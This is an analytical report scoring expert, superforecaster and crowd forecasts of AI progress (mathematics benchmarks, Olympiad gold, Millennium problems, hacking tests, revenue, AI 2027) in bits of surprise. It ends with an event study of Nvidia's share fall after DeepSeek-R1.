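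Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He had not expected their forecast for 2025 to be so high, and he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. But he was judging his colleagues mostly from conversations, because hardly any of them had written down a forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored against the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published advances would give 74.2%.

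One participant said they had not answered the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Anyone with that knowledge who did answer would have looked like an excellent forecaster.

### The Persuasion Tournament and the Olympiad

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

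The Olympiad result came in July 2025. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an experimental model worked on that year's problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and are converted here into bits.

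| What happened | Superforecasters | Bits | Domain experts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 | 24.6% | 2.2 |

The Olympiad result was about as surprising to the superforecasters as five or six heads in a row from a fair coin. The domain experts gave it almost four times the probability, so their surprise was 1.9 bits lower. The result is also the least ambiguous of the four events to score, because a gold medal has a fixed threshold. For a test score, the probability depends on how wide a range of scores counts as a match.

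Events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, so a single unlikely event does not show that a forecaster was wrong to call it unlikely. All four results exceeded what most participants expected, which is stronger evidence of error, but the misses were not independent because the same general advance in language models lay behind all four results. Anyone who underestimated that advance would have missed on every question.

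The participants were cautious about AI but too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost less than it did.

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly disagreed about the Olympiad before the tournament began. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The gold medal therefore surprised Christiano by 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky by at most 2.6 bits. Halving a probability adds one bit of surprise, and Christiano agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit"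 if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because both men expected that outcome and it would be weak evidence about who was right.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These estimates are unusually good evidence about dissonance because they show how much else he would have to rethink. He cautioned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

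The 2022 forecasts show how surprised someone would have been if they had stopped following the subject that year. By October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, even though the question excluded proprietary models like OpenAI's. Someone who read that forecast would have been much less surprised in July 2025 than the table suggests. To score a minister fairly, an evaluator would need the minister's last belief before the event.

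### FrontierMath before and after o3

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best model at the time solved about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25%.

*We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post written that day, contrasts the result with a prediction by the mathematician Terence Tao that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". *Punctuated equilibria*, a blog post, quotes Timothy Gowers, like Tao a Fields medalist, who thought that getting even one question right was well beyond existing models. The result does not clearly contradict either of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the problems belong to an easiest tier, at about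 the level of an Olympiad or a strong undergraduate, so a model could score 25% without solving any of the hardest. Gowers must have meant the hardest problems too, since models were already solving a few of the others. Neither man gave a probability, so their predictions can't be scored.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the score itself, and it had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. In April 2025, a later OpenAI model had the best result in Epoch AI's own tests, at 19%.

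Murphy and colleagues run the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which in mid-2025 forecast the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers. (A survey of one-year forecasts, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also asked about the benchmark.)

| Median forecast for the best score | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
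| Members of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

When the panel's paper appeared in November 2025, the record was 29%, so the forecast for the nearest date looked good. The forecasts for later dates soon looked much too low. In July 2025, Epoch AI had added a fourth tier of problems, which take experts weeks or months to solve, and the best score at launch was about 5%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026.

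The panel had not forecast the fourth tier, but a model that solves nearly all of it should find the first three easier. The median expert gave a 25% chance that a model would score above 70% on those three tiers by the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra seems very likely to have passed that mark more than a year before the deadline. If it did, the median expert's surprise was at least two bits.

### Open problems and the Riemann hypothesis

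In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

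*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. No version exists that a person could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

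The public had some warning. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result on how many of the relevant points obey it. A reader could have taken this to mean that a proof was near or that it was still out of reach. Most people probably never saw the announcement and learned of the proof from general news such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

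Dated forecasts of such results exist, but many come from small groups. On Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by isinlor (2020), covered whichever problem was solved next. Three more questions come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money: *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. The other row of the table comes from Murphy and colleagues' panel. The table is based on the assumption that the 2026 solutions will meet each question's conditions.

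| Outcome | Date of forecast | Probability given | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves no Millennium problem before July 2025 | November 2024 | 99% | 0.01 |
| AI solves one before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% | 1.7 |
| AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2030 (panel experts) | Mid-2025 | 20.4% | 2.3 |
| Humans and AI together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | October 2025 | 8% | 3.6 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 38% | 1.4 |
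| OpenAI is not the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027 | December 2025 | 95% | 0.07 |

The last row shows that the score on a narrow question can miss surprise. The traders were right that OpenAI would not be first, so they score almost perfectly, but they may have had no idea that another company would have a proof within a year. Forecast dates can show surprise that these scores miss. In late 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. The solution came 33 years earlier, in 2026. Their surprise cannot be calculated in bits because a median alone does not give the probability they put on 2026.

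A question's resolution conditions can distort the score even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help with a Millennium problem by 2030, but only 2% by 2027. The 2027 figure was low because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to accept the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will probably resolve as he expected, although AI had solved two of the problems by November 2026. An evaluator who ignored the acceptance condition would assign him 5.6 bits of surprise, even though he correctly predicted the delay.

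The Riemann proof may never count toward some forecasting questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI that worked independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge produced the proof with Claude, and no journal could print it.

Forecasts over a few months did better until the middle of 2026. On Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, a question about a list of unsolved research problems, forecasters gave about 63% to the correct answer for 1 May 2026, which was one or none, so the result carried only 0.7 bits of surprise. By the summer, even close observers were underestimating AI's progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January predictions, including that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics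 journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the author concluded that this prediction had clearly failed, but on checking found the case more ambiguous.

### Whether forecasts improved, and whether a straight line did better

The best evidence that errors shrank comes from the first two years of Steinhardt's contest. Forecasts in both rounds were for a little under a year ahead. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MATH in the first round and within range in the second, but their error on MMLU grew from about 11 percentage points to about 14. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. That conclusion is based on a handful of questions, and the researchers who chose to register forecasts may have been better informed than those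 who didn't.

Comparisons across longer periods are harder, because forecasts over three years should be worse than forecasts over one. There is also less room for surprise as scores approach 100%. The panel's forecast for the end of 2025 looked accurate with weeks to go, but its forecasts for 2027 were already too low by September 2026. Tracking seems to have helped people predict the next few months of results on a test they were already watching, but there is little sign that it helped them foresee when AI would start to solve famous open problems.

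Forecasters also have to beat rules that need no judgement. Across all 38 questions in the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two such rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured these rules.

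Forecasters of AI in mathematics did not always have a trend to extend. The best published score on MATH had stayed at about 7% up to the forecasts of August 2021, so a trend line would have predicted 7% for June 2022 and done slightly worse than the forecasters. Christiano said there was almost no trend for the Olympiad. There was none for the Riemann hypothesis. Mayland started from the fact that people had solved one Millennium problem since 2000, and that the problems in the set had been open for about a century on average.

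By the time the panel made its forecasts, the best FrontierMath score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those two points gives about 34% for the end of 2025 and 77% for the end of 2027, compared with the experts' 31% and 55%. The line did about as well as the experts for 2025 and looks better for 2027. But two points are a weak basis for a trend, and it is easy to pick a rule that matches the results once they are known. A fair test would need the rule to be written down before the forecasts closed.

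### Forecasters are not ministers

All of these scores measure how surprised forecasters were, and almost no decision makers recorded forecasts. The closest to an exception is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who according to Mayland said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. About 20 months later, a rival company beat DeepMind to solving one with AI. Hassabis gave no probability, and company heads gain from such announcements. Mayland treated the statement as the most important evidence for his own forecast, but also asked himself whether it was hype.

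Murphy and colleagues' panel includes two groups that might stand in for officials. About a third of its experts work on policy, mostly in think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and their forecasts differed little from those of computer scientists. The panel's sample of the public expected much slower progress. Ministers might think like the policy experts if they take advice from them, or more like the public if they get their AI news from television, but nobody has surveyed enough ministers to find out.

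Estimates of a minister's surprise depend heavily on whose forecast stands in for the minister's own, because informed people disagree widely. A quarter of the panel's experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 5.4 bits of surprise, Yudkowsky's forecast of at least 16% gives at most 2.6 bits, and the 30% from one commenter on Christiano's post gives 1.7 bits. A researcher could therefore double or halve the estimate by using a different forecast.

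## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A minister is more likely to ask about hackers, jobs or voters than about mathematics. At the end of 2024, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* collected one group's forecasts of test scores, dangerous capabilities, company revenue and public opinion, all for the same date a year later. AI Digest, a small group that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, set up the survey while commentators were arguing about whether progress had stalled.

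### Who answered the survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) also invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom worry about risks from AI, to take part.

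The respondents were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with the organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 put that date at 2047. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

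These forecasters can't stand in for ministers, but if a group this ready for fast progress underestimated something, most officials who had any expectation about it probably did too. When the group was right, we can infer very little about how surprised an official was.

### Results for 2025

The survey covered FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs to fix, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks. The last column below covers the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

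| Question | Figure before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
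| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The respondents forecast most of the benchmarks well, underestimated hacking and revenue, and overestimated public concern. Their OSWorld forecast is less clearly a success than it first seemed. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but later raised the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The test's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year are hard to compare.

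The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath owes a lot to luck. Before the end of 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, which was already higher than the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, that median was about 30 points below the eventual result, while the median of those who answered after the announcement was about 10 points above it. About a third of the people on the final leaderboard had answered before the announcement and two-thirds after. The 40% forecast combined both groups' answers, so their errors offset each other.

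o3 may also help explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported a score of 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned that a test at that level would soon be close to its ceiling. But o3 had been given five attempts at each problem, so Binksmith and colleagues did not count the score. Under their rules the record at the end of December was about 62%.

Respondents based their Cybench forecasts on an outdated score. The American AI Safety Institute, itself an early-warning effort, had already published a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, but the organisers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but the companies did not. Hacking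 ability exceeded forecasts again in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

The starting figure for revenue was also out of date. It used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion starting from Epoch AI's figure. Most of the error remains even then, because revenue grew faster than the two or three times a year that many respondents had extrapolated.

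For public concern, the organisers used a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Someone can worry a lot about AI and still answer "inflation", so the poll is a crude measure of voters' concern about AI. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a small round number.

The respondents did worst on hacking, money and voters, which ministers have more reason to care about than RE-Bench. Epoch AI attributes this to forecasters having less good data on AI's effects in the world than on test scores, and so less to extrapolate from.

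### OpenAI's risk levels

Under its 2023 safety policy, OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The survey asked for the probability that each grade would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.7 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.6 |
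| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 1.7 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed | – |

A model could reach "high" in the third area either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would not come up with truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents gave too little weight to the second route, which was enough by itself.

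OpenAI replaced its policy in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question would resolve as ambiguous because the new policy tracked biological and chemical risks differently. The organisers later counted it as a yes. If they had left it as ambiguous, the survey would have lost its clearest miss on a dangerous capability. OpenAI also assigned the grade itself, so respondents had to predict how candid the company would be as well as what its models could do.

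A forecast of 30% could still have been a good warning. If preparing for an event costs a tenth as much as the damage that preparation would prevent, preparing makes sense at any probability above 10%. By February 2025, OpenAI had also given a stronger signal. Its safety report on its Deep Research system, which Binksmith and colleagues quote, described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. An official who had read that report would have had little reason to stay at 30%.

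### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and then far surpass human ability during 2027. The story contained enough dates and numbers to check, and the group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace of the quantitative measures at about 0.65 and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

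That figure depends on several choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was well behind the prediction. In the story, scores rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the way. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, the pace was 1.04 measured against the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 against the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph because readers saw that one.

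The group graded the story again in the summer of 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%. Progress had sped up, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AI coding agents as improving faster than the group had expected. But the second grading also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the story had done badly, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The largest error this time was in the prediction about public concern, as the Gallup figure had still not moved.

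The story gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it in bits. It also described the path its writers thought most likely, and the most likely date for an event can be well before the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening. One of the writers, Eli Lifland, expected AI to match the best human programmers around 2030, more than a year later than the date from the group's model. A minister who took the story as a central estimate would have expected too much in 2025.

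The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions made in 2025 did worse than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and someone who always predicted that these events wouldn't happen might well have been right more often. State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, although it publishes a reason for each verdict. One of the two recent hits was a prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. State of AI Report counts this as correct because Kimi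 K3 ranked first on a web-development leaderboard in July 2026, but acknowledges that the lead was neither overall nor lasting.

The misses are more informative, because many of them were early. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did, so the prediction was a miss, but spending later passed that level. A warning that comes true a year late may be as useful as a correct one to a minister deciding whether to order a study, but it's a false alarm to one deciding whether to hold a power station in reserve this winter.

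### The expert panel, and forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, is closer to what an official would call expert opinion. Its experts forecast a score of 31% on FrontierMath. That looked accurate in November 2025 but was about ten points too low by the end of the year, even though the experts had forecast at least five months later than the AI Digest respondents and knew more.

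Most forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The questions don't resolve until 31 December, but several quantities covered by that survey or LEAP had reached or approached the forecast level months earlier. The table draws on LEAP, on forecasts published on Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, and on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market that copies a question from the 2026 survey.

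| Measure | Who forecast, and when | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 50% success | Cotra, January | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts, April–May | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
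| FrontierMath, fourth tier | Manifold traders, May | 60–70% most likely | 97.6% in September |

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that the programming result had also reached the experts' median for 2030. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the test had only 15 problems. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five. The best earlier models had each solved a different one, for a total of three.

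Cotra abandoned the 24-hour forecast within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with ten months of the year left, and that she now guessed over 100 hours by December. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. When LEAP's spring survey of experts opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the rise the experts expected for the year had already happened.

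The Manifold traders gave a 4% chance that a model would score 90% or more on FrontierMath's fourth tier. If the September result counts under the market's rules, which limit how much a model may spend on each problem, its surprise is 4.6 bits. The traders had watched scores climb all spring and were forecasting less than eight months ahead.

LEAP can also measure how much its members changed their minds because, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, it can ask the same people twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's barely moved. Three-quarters of participants stayed within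 a point of their first answer. Their broader views shifted only slightly after nine months of results that beat their forecasts, so their surprise was modest on the dimension of dissonance.

Some of LEAP's questions are harder to interpret. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misunderstood a question about scenarios for AI progress, because its wording mixed beliefs about progress with beliefs about what the panel would later conclude. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

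### False alarms

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored how well superforecasters, experts, the public and company leaders had predicted the previous 18 months. Only the company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This result alone doesn't show that governments should listen to whoever predicts the fastest progress.

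All three risk questions that resolved came out as "yes", which favours a source that always gives high probabilities. A source that gave 95% to every question would have averaged 0.07 bits of surprise, while the median respondents averaged 1.03 bits, slightly worse than giving every question 50%. Like the permanently alarmed minister in the earlier example, the 95% source would have scored badly only when the answer was "no". The question most likely to resolve "no" could not be resolved after OpenAI stopped grading persuasion.

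Anyone who always expected a leap would have been badly wrong about public concern in 2025 and about SWE-bench Verified, and also wrong about FrontierMath in the months after o3. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of about 66%, some 25 points above the result. They had seen one startling jump and expected another. Cotra's forecasts, made a week before o3, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

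The most prominent predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five by September 2026 and found one correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about company leaders in general, and Todd's more favorable assessment comes partly from allowing the leaders extra time.

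A fair test therefore has to fix the deadline in advance and penalize forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low. For forecasts given as an 80% range, a standard rule sets the penalty at the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it. Suppose an alarmist answered "90 to 100%" for every benchmark score. On Cybench, where the result was 82%, the alarmist's penalty would be 10 + 80 = 90 points, slightly less than the 25 + 70 = 95 points for a cautious forecaster who answered "50 to 75%". On FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, the alarmist's penalty would be 10 + 493 = 503 points, compared with 30 for someone who answered "25 to 55%".

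The choice of year matters as much as the scoring rule. At the end of 2025, *AI 2027* looked exaggerated, because progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it predicted. By October 2026, Todd counted it among the most accurate forecasts available, and its revenue forecast had proved too low. It predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. An official who dismissed it as a false alarm after the first grading would have done so just before its accuracy improved. A single year contains too few independent surprises to distinguish a source with foresight from one that always predicts dramatic change.

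### Who used the forecasts

AI Digest invited people to record their expectations so that "we can collectively make better sense of the progress". It meant to help the respondents and others who follow AI closely. The AI Futures Project, for example, used the results to adjust its own forecasts. LEAP has a more ambitious goal, which is to produce predictions precise enough to be useful for policy.

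There is little evidence that a government used any of these forecasts. The best-known case involves *AI 2027*. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, the paper's lead author. It is rare to know that a decision maker had read a forecast by a particular date, but we don't know what Vance believed before reading it or whether he did anything differently afterwards.

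The other link is through a central bank. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, issued the study as a working paper, with the usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect the bank's views. The bank's staff economists almost certainly knew about the study, but that does not show that it influenced interest-rate decisions.

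Neither AI Digest nor Epoch AI names an official who relied on the 2025 survey. This is weak evidence that none did, because civil servants rarely publish what they read and a briefing may include a number without its source. A dated memo citing a forecast, together with a decision based on it, would show that one department relied on the survey.

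## DeepSeek-R1: what a fall in share prices says about surprise

Officials rarely write down what they expect from AI, but share prices provide a daily record of what investors expect companies to earn. A sudden fall suggests that something has contradicted those expectations. Prices are also dated, and nobody can revise them with hindsight. The best-known case in AI is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 after investors became alarmed about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released a week earlier.

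DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published a model called V3 in late December 2024. V3's technical report put the cost of the training run at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on standard tests. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for o1.

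### An event study of Nvidia

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change is due to an event. They first estimate the expected return, which is the return the share would have had that day without the event, usually from how the share has moved with the market in the past. They subtract this from the actual return to get the abnormal return, then compare the abnormal return with the share's normal daily variation to see whether chance could explain it.

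Fintool, a financial data company, gives Nvidia's closing prices as $142.62 on Friday 24 January and $118.42 on Monday 27 January, a return of −17.0%. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that Morningstar's index of the US market fell 1.45% that Monday. If we assume that Nvidia normally moves one for one with the market:

abnormal return = −17.0% − (−1.45%) ≈ −15.5%

If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the market, its expected return would have been −2.9% and its abnormal return −14.1%. Both figures probably understate the effect, because Nvidia makes up a large part of the index and contributed to the index's fall.

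For the last step, suppose that Nvidia's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3% in normal times. The fall would then be about five standard deviations, far outside ordinary variation. We can also rank the fall against earlier ones, without assuming a standard deviation. According to The Edge Singapore, it was Nvidia's biggest drop since March 2020, a span of roughly 1,200 trading days. An event with a one in 1,200 chance carries about 10 bits of surprise.

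Those 10 bits describe the price movement, and investors may have found R1 itself much less surprising. Suppose they had given probability p to some event that would reduce Nvidia's value by L dollars. The share price would already include an expected loss of p × L, so when the event happened the value would fall by the rest:

fall in value = (1 − p) × L

Nvidia's loss of $589 billion in market value fits an event that investors had given a 1% chance (6.6 bits of surprise) and that cost the company $595 billion in total, some of it already reflected in the share price. It fits equally well an event with a 50% chance (1 bit) and a total cost of $1,178 billion. So we can't tell from the price alone how unexpected the event was and how much it mattered. High probabilities are implausible, though, because at 90% the event would have had to cost $5.9 trillion, more than the company's entire value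 of about $3.5 trillion.

### Public for a week before the fall

Share prices fell a week after R1's release and a month after V3's training cost became public, although in the textbook account of markets, prices absorb public information almost at once. Nvidia's shares ended the week of R1's release slightly higher than they started it, so an event study dated to the release would have found no bad news for Nvidia.

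Public attention took longer to build. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak in attention to 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US rankings. As with ChatGPT, a free and popular product drew people's attention to technology that already existed.

Investors learned some new facts that week. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that prices moved after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. On 20 January, an investor had only DeepSeek's own claims about R1's quality and could not know that millions of people would want it. An investor who understood R1 might also have kept Nvidia shares until others seemed likely to sell. The date of the fall therefore marks when enough investors had noticed R1 and realised that others had too.

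People aren't surprised by a development until they recognize it, so most investors were surprised only on or shortly before 27 January, although they could have read the main facts in December. Drawing their attention to V3's report could have given them a month of lead time, whereas a better forecast would not have helped them much.

### Rival readings of the fall

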